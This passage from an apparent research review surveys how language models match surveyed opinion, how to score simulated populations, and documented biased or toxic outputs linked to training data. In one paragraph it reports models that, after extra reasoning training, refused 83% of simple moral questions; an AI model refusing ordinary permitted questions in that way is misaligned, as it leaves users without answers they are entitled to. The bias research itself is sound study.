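An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this explanation. They moved models' opinions almost all the way from one political party's answers to the other's, but scores on three tests of social bias did not consistently change with them. Post-training also does not push every model in the same direction. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examined how models weigh a person's preferences against the customs of that person's culture. Post-training made Llama more likely to put the person's preferences first, while it made DeepSeek and Mistral more likely to follow custom.

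## How closely model answers match surveyed populations

Researchers use surveys to judge whether a model's defaults match a population's views. They put a survey's questions to the model and compare its answers with those of the people who took the survey.

The simpler way to compare a model with a surveyed population is to give it only the question and the possible answers, which tests its default. Researchers can also describe a respondent in the prompt, such as a married 45-year-old woman in Mexico with a job and a secondary education, and ask how she would answer. Repeating this for thousands of people from a real survey produces a simulated population, or "silicon sample", which researchers can break down by group.

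A model's survey answers can depend on details unrelated to opinion. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* put questions from the American Community Survey, a US census survey, to 43 models. The models tended to choose options in certain positions or with certain labels, such as "A". When the researchers shuffled the options to correct for this, the answers were close to random, whatever the model's size or training data. Random answers will most closely match those of whichever group has the most evenly spread answers, so a close match does not prove that a model has learned the group's views.

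### Early studies of GPT-3 and ChatGPT

Argyle and colleagues made the case for silicon samples in *Out of One, Many* (2022), using GPT-3. They accepted that people who write online do not represent the public, but argued that describing the respondent gets around this. If V is a person's vote and B is their background, the share of people who vote a certain way is

P(V) = Σ P(V|B) × P(B)

where the sum runs over all backgrounds. A web corpus gets P(B), the mix of backgrounds, wrong. Argyle and colleagues took the mix from real surveys instead, mainly the American National Election Studies (ANES), by writing a short first-person description of each participant. GPT-3 then had to supply only P(V|B), which is how people with a given background vote. This works only if the model has learned how each group answers.

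In Argyle and colleagues' first study, GPT-3 listed four words to describe Democrats and four to describe Republicans, as participants in an earlier survey had done. Another 2,873 people then judged 7,675 lists without knowing which were which. They thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's came from humans. The content was also similar: 72.6% of the human lists and 66.8% of GPT-3's included personality traits. In two further studies, the simulated respondents showed much the same relationships between background, attitudes and behaviour as the real ones. Argyle and colleagues concluded that, for American politics, researchers could try out hypotheses on a "silicon sample" of simulated respondents before paying for a survey.

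In 2023 Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion. They scored how closely models' answers matched those of various American groups, with 1 meaning an identical spread of answers. *AI political opinions differ from most Americans*, a summary of their study, gives figures for text-davinci-003, a post-trained OpenAI model. Telling the model to answer like a Democrat raised its score against Democrats from 0.718 to 0.767, and the equivalent instruction for Republicans raised its score against them from 0.679 to 0.748. Each instruction closed only about a fifth of the gap to a perfect match. Post-trained models also resembled liberal, educated and wealthy people more than the population as a whole, which may partly reflect who rated their answers.

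In 2024, James Bisbee and colleagues ran a test much closer to the one by Argyle and colleagues. They gave ChatGPT descriptions of 7,530 ANES participants, including their party and ideology, and had it answer 30 times for each. The questions asked how warmly the person felt towards 16 groups, such as Muslims or the Republican Party, on a scale from 0 to 100. ChatGPT's averages all fell within one standard deviation of the human averages. This is a loose test, because one standard deviation was roughly 20 points, but ChatGPT also ranked the groups in much the same order as people did.

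The results were worse within each party. The Democrats ChatGPT simulated liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, often by 10 or 20 points. Its answers also varied less from person to person than real people's answers did. Bisbee and colleagues then ran the kind of regression political scientists use to relate age, race or income to opinion. In 48% of cases the relationship differed significantly from the one in the human data, and in about a third of those it was in the opposite direction.

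Such errors could ruin the use that Argyle and colleagues had in mind. Suppose a researcher wants to know how many people to survey to detect a rise in hostility between the parties since 2012. ChatGPT's answers imply that 33 people would be enough for a 99% chance of detecting it, while the human data imply about 300. The exercise would also be hard to repeat, because the same prompt produced different answers in April and July 2023, after OpenAI updated the model.

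These findings conflict less than the conclusions do. When the description includes a person's party, a model can predict many answers from what it has learned about Democrats and Republicans, and much online text makes the writer's party obvious. Bisbee and colleagues found that ChatGPT reproduced the effects of ideology better than those of any other characteristic. Few web pages reveal whether the writer is widowed or left school at 16, so a model has less chance to learn how such people answer. This explanation is plausible, but none of these studies tested it.

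### Errors that change from one question to the next

*Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues, 2025) tested models with descriptions of people that left out their politics. It used four questions from the World Values Survey, which asks the same questions in many countries. The four questions were about happiness, political ideology, religious attendance and trust in other people. The study divided respondents from Australia, Germany, Mexico, Russia and the United States into 687 groups by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status. Most of the models' answers were worse than the predictions of a simple regression on the same characteristics, and only slightly better than shuffling the survey answers at random.

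The models also gave nearly the same answers for different groups. On a scale where 0 means identical answers and 1 means opposite extremes, the typical distance between two groups' answers about happiness was 0.115 in the survey and 0.033 for Mixtral, an open model. In *Population Fidelity*, da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026) reran the analysis on the original outputs and got exactly the same figures.

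Because a model's answers varied so little, its error for a group depended mostly on how far that group's answers were from the model's average answer. In some cases this distance explained about 95% of the variation in error. A model could therefore seem to represent German pensioners well on happiness only because their answers were close to what it answered for everyone.

Boelaert and colleagues found that the groups a model favoured changed from one question to the next with no clear pattern, which they called "machine bias". Critics of silicon samples had mostly expected a social bias, in which a model consistently favours certain groups, such as educated liberals. Machine bias is harder to correct. If a model always favoured young people, a researcher could give its older respondents more weight. If the favoured group changes with every question, the researcher needs human answers to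 every question, and would then have little need for the model.

### How to score a simulated population

Da Silva and colleagues argue that, besides varying too little, a model's answers can differ between the wrong groups. Their framework measures these two failures separately.

It starts with the distance between two sets of answers to a question with K ordered options. If *p* and *q* are the shares of people choosing each option, the distance is

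d(p, q) = 1/(K − 1) × Σₖ |Σⱼ≤ₖ (pⱼ − qⱼ)|

where *k* runs from 1 to K − 1. The inner sum compares how many people in each set chose option *k* or an earlier one. The distance measures how far answers would have to move along the scale to turn one set into the other. With four options, it is 1/3 if everyone in one set says "very happy" and everyone in the other says "quite happy", and 1 if the second set all say "not at all happy". For a yes-or-no question, it is simply the difference between the two shares of "yes".

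The framework then calculates three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between each group's answers in the survey and the model's answers for that group.
- Adaptability compares the typical (median) distance between pairs of groups in the model with that in the survey. It is the smaller of the two divided by the larger, so halving the differences between groups costs as much as doubling them.
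- Structure is the rank correlation between the two lists of distances, with negative values counted as 0. It is high if the groups that are furthest apart in the survey are also furthest apart in the model.

Suppose three equal-sized age groups answer whether most people can be trusted. In the survey, 30% of the young, 40% of the middle-aged and 80% of the old say yes, so the average is 50%. Three imaginary models all match this average exactly but are wrong about every group.

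| | Young | Middle-aged | Old | Average | Accuracy | Adaptability | Structure | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 30% | 40% | 80% | 50% | | | | |
| Flat model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exaggerating model | 20% | 35% | 95% | 50% | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.84 |
| Shuffled model | 40% | 80% | 30% | 50% | 0.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The flat model is off by 20, 10 and 30 points, or 20 on average, so its accuracy is 0.80. Its answers do not differ between groups, so its other two scores are 0.

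In the survey, the distances between the groups are 10, 40 and 50 points, with a median of 40. The exaggerating model's median distance is 60, which gives an adaptability of 40/60, or 0.67. Its distances are in the same order as the survey's, with the young and the middle-aged closest together and the young and the old furthest apart, so its structure is 1.

The shuffled model has the right amount of difference between groups, so its adaptability is 1. But its answers for the young and the old are the most alike, whereas those two groups are furthest apart in the survey. The rank correlation is −0.5, which counts as 0.

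The overall score is the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. An ordinary average would give the shuffled model 0.56, even though anyone using it to study age would conclude that the middle-aged are the most trusting. With a geometric mean, a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. Da Silva and colleagues chose it because they think a simulated population has to meet all three conditions. Someone who only needs a national average could reasonably disagree, and the framework reports agreement with the average separately.

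### Accurate on average, wrong about the differences

Da Silva and colleagues used the same survey questions and groups as Boelaert and colleagues. They tested six open models with roughly 2 to 31 billion parameters, both as released and after extra training, along with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and the older Mixtral. For most models, they collected answers both by reading the probabilities of the options and by having the model write an answer. This made 164 combinations of model version, question and method.

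The median accuracy was 0.83 and the median structure was 0.06. Structure was the lowest of the three scores in 159 of the 164 combinations, and accuracy was never the lowest. But the median accuracy was still below that of the flat model, which predicts the survey's overall average for every group and scores between 0.85 and 0.92 depending on the question. Only 7 combinations beat the flat model. For most purposes, a researcher would have estimated each group's answers more accurately by using the average instead of the language model.

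Among the recent models as released, 43 of 52 combinations showed smaller differences between groups than the survey, and nine showed larger ones. The correlation behind the structure score exceeded 0.1 in only one of those nine, so differences of the right size, or larger, did not show that a model had learned which groups differ.

Part of the low structure score may come from the survey's small samples. The groups average only 39 people, so chance affects their answers. If 30% of people in each of two populations trust others, samples of that size will typically differ by about 7 points. Even a model that matched each population's views exactly would therefore get some of the distances in the wrong order.

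Chance cannot explain everything, though, because some models did much better on one question. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.73 overall for religious attendance, which is possible only with a structure of at least 0.46. GPT-3 had scored 0 on the same question. Terra also beat GPT-3 on happiness and trust but did slightly worse on political ideology, with 0.27 against 0.32. The comparison is loose because the two models differ in many ways, but it suggests that newer models have learned more about how groups differ, at least on some subjects. The other recent models in the study are fairly small, so the medians are weak evidence about the largest ones. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) tested a quick and a slow way of generating silicon samples with GPT-5.4 and found that both still differed meaningfully from human samples.

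### Training on survey answers

Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024) point out in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research* that language models were not designed to generate faithful survey data. One possible remedy is to train them on survey answers.

Da Silva and colleagues used a method called CultureLLM. They took 50 questions from the World Values Survey, added 1,000 paraphrases, and paired each with one answer based on Mexican respondents' overall responses. They trained each of six open models on these pairs, and separately on a similar German set. None of the four test questions was in the training data.

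Training on Mexican answers moved the models closer to the Mexican average, by 0.038 on a scale from 0 to 1. It did not improve how they represented differences within Mexico, where the overall score fell by 0.010. Structure hardly changed, and median adaptability fell from 0.62 to 0.42. Training on German answers moved the models away from the German average.

The method probably caused the fall in adaptability. Each question had a single correct answer for the whole country, so the models learned to give the same answer for a student in Mexico City and a retired farmer in Chiapas.

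Other kinds of training data may work better, but the evidence is thin. Da Silva and colleagues also trained one small model on the full spread of answers in each of 46 countries. The median overall score rose from 0.26 to 0.33, though the training data included two of the four test questions. Training on the answers of 22 groups of Americans lowered it to 0.17. That data includes differences only between American groups, while the test covers five countries.

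In *PHORECAST*, Qadri, Nhu and colleagues (2025) report results that look much more encouraging. They showed about 1,000 Americans posters on subjects such as smoking and vaccination, and recorded each person's reactions, such as fear, hope and motivation, mostly on a scale from 1 to 9. They then trained models to predict a person's reactions from a description of that person, which could include personality test results and some of their other answers. To test whether the models' predictions carried over to new groups, they left one group at a time out of the training data. The table shows how often Llama 3.2 11B's prediction was within two points of the person's answer.

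| Group left out of training | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Women aged 25 to 34 | 56.2% | 72.9% |
| People in technology earning $100,000 or more | 51.0% | 72.7% |
| Non-Christian men | 50.7% | 76.6% |

Training on individual reactions clearly helped with people from groups the model had not seen, but the task differs from the one in *Population Fidelity*. Getting within two points on a nine-point scale is fairly easy, and a model can do it more often by learning how people usually react to health posters, without learning how non-Christian men differ from anyone else. In the study's main test, the untrained Llama came within two points 61% of the time and a random baseline did so 66% of the time, so some of the gain may have come from learning to use the scale.

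Another of their experiments suggests that group membership contributed little. With only a person's demographic details, the trained model came within two points 74.9% of the time, and hiding seven of those details lowered this by 2.2 percentage points. With the person's other reactions to the same poster, it came within two points 95% of the time. A model can therefore predict individuals well from their own answers even if it has learned little about how groups differ.

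The people in the unseen groups had joined the same survey through the same website or LinkedIn, and had reacted to the same kind of poster. Qadri and colleagues warn against applying the results outside the United States. In the main test, results for some small groups were worse after training. Llama's accuracy for non-binary people fell from 72% to 53%, but this is based on only 36 answers.

### How the choice of test shapes the verdict

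*Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on whether language models represent demographic groups. Of these papers, 29% concluded that models do, 32% concluded that they do not, and 34% reached a mixed verdict. The rest gave no conclusion.

These figures cover more than opinion surveys. Only 23% of the papers simulate people, while 43% concern advice, such as medical or hiring recommendations. Sen and colleagues also counted a paper as favourable if it reported a successful method for reducing bias, even though that result may not apply to the models people actually use. This could help explain why 63% of the papers that used extra training were favourable, compared with 24% of those that prompted a model to take on a persona.

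Still, the favourable papers tended to use easier tests. 30% of them gave only an overall result, with no breakdown by group, compared with 10% of the unfavourable ones. All three imaginary models in the trust example would pass such a test perfectly. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026), for instance, compares models with polls on how favourably Americans viewed the 2024 presidential candidates. Overall results like these can show whether a model follows national opinion, but not whether it matches views to the right groups.

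The choice of groups matters too. Among papers that found models representative on race, 47% did not list the racial groups they had studied, compared with 9% of those that found the opposite. Studies that included non-binary people or smaller racial groups more often found models unrepresentative. Sen and colleagues also found that many papers with favourable results relied on multiple-choice answers or ignored how much a model's answers vary. A model that gives the same typical answer each time it responds as a Republican can match the Republican average but miss the disagreement among Republicans.

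More than a third of the papers (36%) named no target population, so they had no particular population to check the model against. Of these papers, 45% were favourable, compared with 22% of those explicitly about the United States and 11% of those about the whole world.

Most of the papers with an identifiable population were about the United States, where models probably do best. In *Performance and biases of Large Language Models in public opinion simulation*, Qu and Wang tested ChatGPT on the World Values Survey and found that it simulated opinion better in Western, English-speaking and developed countries, which also supply much of the text on the web. A review of studies that covered the world's population more evenly would probably contain fewer favourable findings.

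## Documented harmful outputs and how far the training data explains them

Training data can contribute to errors that harm the people a model serves or describes. If a corpus contains little language from a group, the model may work badly for its members. If much of the text about a group is distorted, the model may learn a caricature. It may also treat whatever is most common in the corpus as right for everyone, or reproduce hostile text.

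Most of the evidence comes from controlled tests, in which researchers change one detail of a prompt and compare the answers. Incidents in real products are harder to interpret because the company's instructions to the model, the model's post-training and the way people use the product can all affect the output. The evidence linking an output to the training data is strongest where researchers changed the data and the output changed too. Counting how often something appears in the corpus gives weaker evidence, and in some cases the link is only plausible.

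### Worse service for some speakers

According to Axios' *AI can't hear everyone equally* (2025), leading speech recognition systems make many more mistakes transcribing Black speakers than white speakers. Some employers use such systems to transcribe and score job interviews, schools use them for oral reading tests, and some doctors use them to take notes. Transcription errors may lower a pupil's score for a correct reading or put wrong information in a patient's medical record.

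*Linguistic Distance Segregates Latent Representations in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2026) found that English speech recognisers make more errors the further a speaker's first language is from English. The pattern did not hold in one of the datasets, and one recogniser, CanaryV2, handled accents better than the others. A shortage of training recordings in these accents could explain the pattern, but an accent very unlike the majority's may be harder to learn even from plenty of recordings.

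Models that answer spoken questions can also give less helpful answers to speakers with some accents. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared three such models' answers to speakers with six accents. The answers were about equally polite for every accent, with 88% of respectfulness comparisons ending in a tie, but they were not equally helpful. LFM2-Audio's answers scored 0.59 points lower for helpfulness with an Eastern European accent than with a southern British one, while the largest gap for Qwen3-Omni was 0.14. Users are unlikely to notice that an answer is less helpful when it is still polite.

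How much a speaker's voice affects a model's answers seems to depend on the task. *VIBE* (2026), which uses recordings of real people, found that accent affected models most when they gave advice and least when they reviewed job candidates. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (Wei, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models were fairly robust to demographic factors when answering spoken exam questions in English, Chinese and Korean. The language of the question and the order of the options had more effect. The two papers' results don't necessarily conflict, because a multiple-choice test leaves little room for one speaker to get a more helpful answer than another.

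The cause of a failure in a real product can be hard to find. In July 2025, Derby City Council's AI assistant struggled to understand a radio presenter who used local words such as "mardy" (complaining) and "duck" (a term of affection), as Burke (2025) reports in *AI chatbots are 'alarmingly' biased against dialect speakers*. The model may have learned too little Derbyshire dialect, a speech recogniser may have transcribed the words incorrectly, or the council's instructions may have limited what the assistant could answer.

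*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) calls models' poor handling of African American Language (AAL) a "direct result" of how little AAL is in their training data. Counts of AAL in the training data make this plausible, but Yang's comparison with machine translation suggests that scarcity does not fully explain the problem.

### Muslims and violence in three generations of GPT

In *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, Abid and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 continue the phrase "Two Muslims walked into a" 100 times. They counted 66 of the continuations as violent, meaning that they contained words such as "shooting" or "killing". Prompts about other religious groups produced significantly fewer violent continuations. The weapons and settings varied, so GPT-3 was not just repeating a few headlines.

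Hemmatian and Varshney (2022), in *Debiased Large Language Models Still Associate Muslims with Uniquely Violent Acts*, repeated the test on a later version of GPT-3 whose post-training aimed to remove biased and toxic output. This version produced few violent continuations when the prompt used the word "Muslims", but far more when common Muslim names replaced it. The names of Muslim celebrities from peaceful professions had a smaller effect. This fits the earlier account of how context works, because the corpus describes celebrities in detail, whereas a common name indicates little beyond a likely religion.

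The improvement did not last. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) found that the bias was many times stronger in ChatGPT, whether the prompt used names or the word "Muslims".

The association between Muslims and violence probably comes from the many English-language news stories that mention Muslims in connection with war and terrorism. Counting how often the corpus links the two, as Yahia and colleagues did for other stereotypes, would give better evidence. The first post-trained version started from GPT-3, so the pretraining corpus cannot explain why that version improved. How often the association appeared in the output depended heavily on post-training.

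### Judging people by their dialect

Sociolinguists study attitudes to dialects with the matched guise technique, in which listeners rate recordings of the same message in different varieties. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted this technique to test 12 language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. They put a tweet in African American Language into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be", measured the probability of various adjectives as the next word, and repeated this with a standard English version of the tweet. They used 2,019 such pairs, as well as unrelated tweets in each variety.

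The adjectives GPT-4 linked most strongly to the AAL tweets were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt mentioned African Americans directly, the model's top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

Hofmann and colleagues also gave the models hypothetical trials in which the defendant's tweet was the only evidence. The models preferred conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in AAL and in 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants who had committed murder, they preferred a death sentence to a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with AAL tweets and 22.8% with standard English tweets. These figures show that dialect can affect a model's decision, but they do not predict how often it would do so in practice, because no court decides cases this way.

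Post-training made the models' descriptions of African Americans more favourable only when the prompt named the group. On a scale from −2 to 2, the favourability of the adjectives used in those descriptions rose from −0.2 in GPT-3 to 1.0 in GPT-3.5, while that of the adjectives for AAL tweets stayed close to −1. Larger models predicted AAL text better than smaller ones but showed more prejudice against its speakers.

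Hofmann and colleagues argue that the prejudice comes from web text, which includes parodies of AAL, and that developers filter out open racism but overlook this kind. They did not test this by changing the training data. Deas and colleagues found many inauthentic AAL texts in C4, but nobody has shown that those texts cause the judgements.

Later models still rate AAL speakers less favourably. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three newer models rate the same 2,019 pairs on 12 traits. Standard English got better ratings on nearly every trait, though mostly by small or moderate amounts. The gaps usually grew when a model was given both versions at once, by 52% on average for DeepSeek-V3. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants against each other may therefore get a more biased result than one who has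 it score them separately.

In these side-by-side comparisons, telling two of the models which tweet was in AAL widened the gaps. Kondapally and colleagues say this contradicts the 2024 study, in which naming African Americans produced flattering adjectives. However, their own prompts named a dialect rather than a group, and post-training may have covered only prompts that name the group.

Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, found much larger effects. He asked 19 models, including GPT-5, yes-or-no questions about matched versions of short texts. On average, the models were 77 percentage points less likely to call an introduction professional when it was written in AAL, 69 points less likely to call its writer educated and 31 points less likely to call the writer hireable. All 19 models judged the AAL versions less favourably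 on all three questions. These results come from only 15 pairs of introductions, and "professional" may partly measure formality. Adding a version in casual standard English would show how much of the gap is specific to AAL. Hofmann and colleagues tested whether a general bias against non-standard writing explained their own results and concluded that it did not.

AAL also differs from standard English in both its prestige and the race associated with its speakers, so comparing the two cannot separate the effects of race and prestige. Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji therefore added Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin to the comparison, according to Dalhousie News' *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (2026). Ten open models judged the writers of 260 sets of matched sentences as possible tenants, neighbours and roommates, and associated different dialects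 with different stereotypes.

### Why names give the opposite result in hiring

Törnberg also tested names, using 211 short biographies that were identical apart from the name. All 19 models rated people with Black or Arab names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 points for Black names and 8 points for Arab names. Knowledge at Wharton reports a similar result from an experiment with résumés and interview transcripts, in which models rated women and people of colour above white men.

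A model that copied human hiring decisions should do the opposite and disadvantage applicants with minority names, since employers in audit studies call them back less often. Törnberg suspects that post-training has overcorrected the bias that auditors can most easily check. Other stereotypes remained. 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined, by 6 points on average. An audit that changed only the names on job applications would miss both this stereotype and the much larger effect of dialect.

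Unequal outcomes in hiring software don't always come from a language corpus. *Stanford study reveals bias toward Black and Asian applicants in AI hiring* (Sunil, 2026) reports on 4 million real applications to 156 employers. Most of the analysis concerned Pymetrics, a tool that scores applicants on online games. If it had recommended Black and Asian applicants as often as the most favoured group, 40,000 more of their applications would have reached the next stage. The researchers also warn that when employers share a model, an applicant gets the same score from each one. The same could happen if many employers used one language model.

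A person who makes the final choice may not correct a model's bias. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people picked job candidates with help from simulated language models. Their choices tended to follow the models' biases.

### Stories with hardly any female animals

A model's default can do harm even when no single answer is wrong. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six models to continue a story in which an animal says that it must go to a river, farm, kitchen or store. The prompt gave no hint of the animal's sex. They collected 23,800 stories and compared them with continuations of the river version from 1,327 survey respondents.

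| Who continued the story | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, river | 46.7% | 39.8% | 13.4% |
| Six models, river | 65.6% | 31.6% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.1, all settings | 33.0% | 65.2% | 1.8% |
| OLMo 3, all settings | 85.3% | 11.5% | 3.2% |

The training data probably explain why most of the characters are male. According to UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh had earlier examined 300 popular children's books and found that most common animals were usually male, including over 90% of frogs and wolves. But the models favoured males much more than people did, creating eleven male characters for every female one in the river stories, compared with people's three. The people surveyed were readers of a data journalism site, so the general public might have written fewer female characters.

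Finkley and colleagues suspect that developers trained the models to avoid gender in ambiguous cases, and argue that this neutrality erases female characters. Neutrality can be only part of the explanation, because GPT-5.1 used neutral wording less often than people did and still made only 1.8% of its animals female. If the models had still avoided gender at the same rate but kept people's ratio of males to females, 8.7% of the river animals would have been female, about three times the actual share.

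Post-training that favours the most likely answer could turn a three-to-one majority into a much larger one. Among OpenAI's models, 40% of GPT-4o's characters were male, compared with 65% of GPT-5.1's. This difference also suggests that post-training matters, although the two models' pretraining data may differ too.

### Hostile text and a training experiment

The best evidence that training data cause harmful output comes from Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They took 100,000 sentences from OpenWebText, cut each in half, and had each of five models continue the first half 25 times. Perspective, an automatic detector, then scored the continuations for toxicity. GPT-3 produced at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic openings and 50% of the non-toxic ones.

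The 50% figure sounds worse than it is, because it would mean that about 3% of individual continuations were toxic if every opening carried the same risk. The researchers also chose the source sentences so that half were toxic as a whole. At least a third of the harmless openings must therefore have come from toxic sentences, and a model that continued them as the original writers did would often produce something toxic. Perspective also makes mistakes, and tends to overestimate toxicity in AAL and in text that mentions minorities.

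Gehman and colleagues then trained GPT-2 further on non-toxic documents, and separately on toxic ones. The table shows how often each version produced at least one toxic text in 25 attempts. The last row is for the original model with a list of offensive words blocked.

| Version of GPT-2 | No opening | Non-toxic opening | Toxic opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
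| Further training on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| Original with words blocked | 27% | 43% | 81% |

The choice of text very probably caused the difference between the two retrained versions, because they started from the same model and were given the same test. Text from a respectable source can still lead to harmful output. GPT-1, which was trained on books, had the highest rate of the five models after non-toxic openings (60%), and Gehman and colleagues found a lot of toxic text in its corpus.

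Later models can still produce toxic text from toxic prompts, though *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found that fine-tuned models do so less. Further post-training can undo some of that improvement. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 of the toxic openings to compare ordinary post-trained models with versions that had extra training in step-by-step reasoning. With neutral instructions, the average toxicity score was 17.7% for the ordinary models, 31.4% after reinforcement learning and 41.9% after training on worked examples. Telling the models to avoid toxic language lowered the score of those trained on worked examples only to 40.9%.

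The models in each pair share a pretraining corpus, so that corpus cannot explain the increase. The models trained on worked examples also refused to answer 83% of simple moral questions, compared with under 1% before, so the extra training may have damaged them more generally, and the results do not show that reasoning makes models hostile.

### Would a representative corpus still cause harm?

Even a perfectly representative sample of human writing would contain prejudice, because people write prejudiced things. A model that matched the sample exactly would reproduce them at the same rate. Prejudice against AAL speakers, for example, also exists offline. Hofmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which listeners thought a speaker giving an alibi was more criminal, less educated and less trustworthy when they used AAL.

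The usual reply, which Bender and colleagues made about web text, is that whose prejudices a model learns depends on its training corpus. Abdullah grew up speaking the dialect of Chittagong, one of the most stigmatised in Bangladesh. An English-language corpus probably contains little prejudice against that dialect but plenty of the American prejudice against AAL. The biases of the clinical models described earlier also differed depending on their corpus.

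Both arguments can be right about the same corpus. For example, suppose a group makes up 5% of a population. Its members write about the group ten times as often as other people do, and never with hostility, while 20% of what outsiders write about it is hostile. The table shows how the text about this group changes as developers collect more or less of its members' writing.

| Rate of collecting members' writing, compared with outsiders' | Text about the group by its own members | Hostile text about the group |
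|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5% | 19% |
| Equal | 34% | 13% |
| Ten times | 84% | 3% |

Correcting the skew lowers the hostile share from 19% to 13%, so in this example about two-thirds of the hostility would remain in a proportionate corpus. Outsiders still write most of the text about a small group, even though each member writes about it far more often than each outsider does. To reduce the hostility further, developers can either deliberately depart from the population's proportions, by giving the group's own writing extra weight or removing hostile text, or leave the corpus alone and use post-training to change what the model writes.

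The right remedy therefore depends on how the harm arises. More recordings of an accent should help a speech recogniser understand it, because the main problem is a lack of examples. Adding more children's books like the popular ones would not make a model write about female bears more often, because those books would repeat the same imbalance. For AAL, more everyday writing by its speakers could replace some of the parody in the training data, but it would not remove other people's opinions of those speakers.

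## How to assess whether a corpus or a model is representative

Choosing a sensible remedy requires knowing what a corpus lacks and which people a model works poorly for. Survey researchers have long compared samples with populations, and most of their methods also work for text, although researchers usually have to infer who wrote a web page.

### A procedure in five steps

Suppose a company is building an assistant to read patients' messages to American clinics. It plans to train the assistant on C4 and wants to know whether C4 contains enough African American Language (AAL).

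1. Name the target population and the use. The population is Americans who use AAL when they write to a clinic, which is a smaller group than African Americans. The use is understanding their messages, not writing in AAL.
2. Choose the sense of "representative". To understand AAL, a model needs examples of all its common constructions, so the company should look at coverage. Proportions would matter more if it wanted to know which variety the model writes by default.
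3. Find a reference. A census gives the size of an age group or a region, and a survey gives people's opinions, but the American census doesn't ask about dialect. The best reference here is probably a designed corpus, such as the Corpus of Regional African American Language, which consists of recorded interviews.
4. Measure the same features in the corpus and in the reference, with the same tool.
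5. Estimate the error of the measurement, including chance differences between samples and the mistakes of any classifier.

Deas and colleagues did something close to this for C4. They used a program that detects 17 grammatical constructions of AAL, and compared its results with what linguists know about how common each is. Nouns without a plural "-s" are common among AAL speakers but hardly appeared in C4. Leaving out "is" or "are", as in "he running", was the most frequent construction in the version of C4 without a blocklist but much rarer in the standard version, which has one. The blocklist therefore changed the relative frequency of AAL constructions as well as the amount of AAL.

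To find out whether the finished model understands the patients, the company still has to test it on messages like theirs.

### Documentation

An outsider can start with the documentation, if there is any. Two well-known templates date from 2018. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets, in which a dataset's creators explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and which uses it suits. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements, which are specific to language data and cover the language variety, the speakers or writers, the people who labelled the data, and the situation in which the language was produced.

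Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard want to add questions about representativeness to such templates. They warn that if creators don't say whom a dataset represents, later users may assume it represents everyone.

Even simple documentation can show how unevenly a corpus covers different languages. Piktus and colleagues list how much text each language or language group has in ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte corpus of the BLOOM model. English has 470 gigabytes and Basque has 2.4. The Niger-Congo languages, a group that includes Swahili and Yoruba, have 0.48 gigabytes in total, a fifth as much as Basque, which has only about a million speakers. But the creators of a web corpus usually can't fill in the part of a data statement that describes the writers.

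### Searching a corpus

Researchers can also search an open corpus. The ROOTS search tool, by Piktus and colleagues, offered exact search and a looser search for related text, and showed snippets of up to 128 words. When they searched for "Two Muslims", many passages from OSCAR, a web-crawled part of the corpus, mentioned violence or terrorism, while passages from Wikipedia and scientific papers were more varied. A search can therefore show which source an association comes from. They also found 231 references to the death of Queen Elizabeth, all about Elizabeth I, who died in 1603. Someone who only counted these references might have concluded that BLOOM's training data covered the death of Elizabeth II.

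*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) provides tools for counting and searching across several large corpora. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes a faster index that finds exact sequences of any length. One machine with 128 processor cores can build the index for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days. Its public website has covered Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4.

Public access has since shrunk. According to *InfiniSearch* (2026), the indexes for ROOTS and *What's In My Big Data?* are offline or must be self-hosted, which leaves infini-gram as the only known public search service for a corpus of this size.

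Searching a corpus works for names and fixed phrases, but much less well for finding text written by a particular group of people. For example, a search for "he be driving" finds the African American Language (AAL) construction, but also "should he be driving?" To estimate how much text a group wrote, researchers need to read a sample or use a classifier.

### Correcting a classifier's count

A classifier can label every document in a corpus, but it makes mistakes. To correct its count, researchers have people check a sample of the labels. They can use stratified sampling, which means dividing the documents into groups, drawing a random sample from each, and weighting each group's result by the group's share of the corpus.

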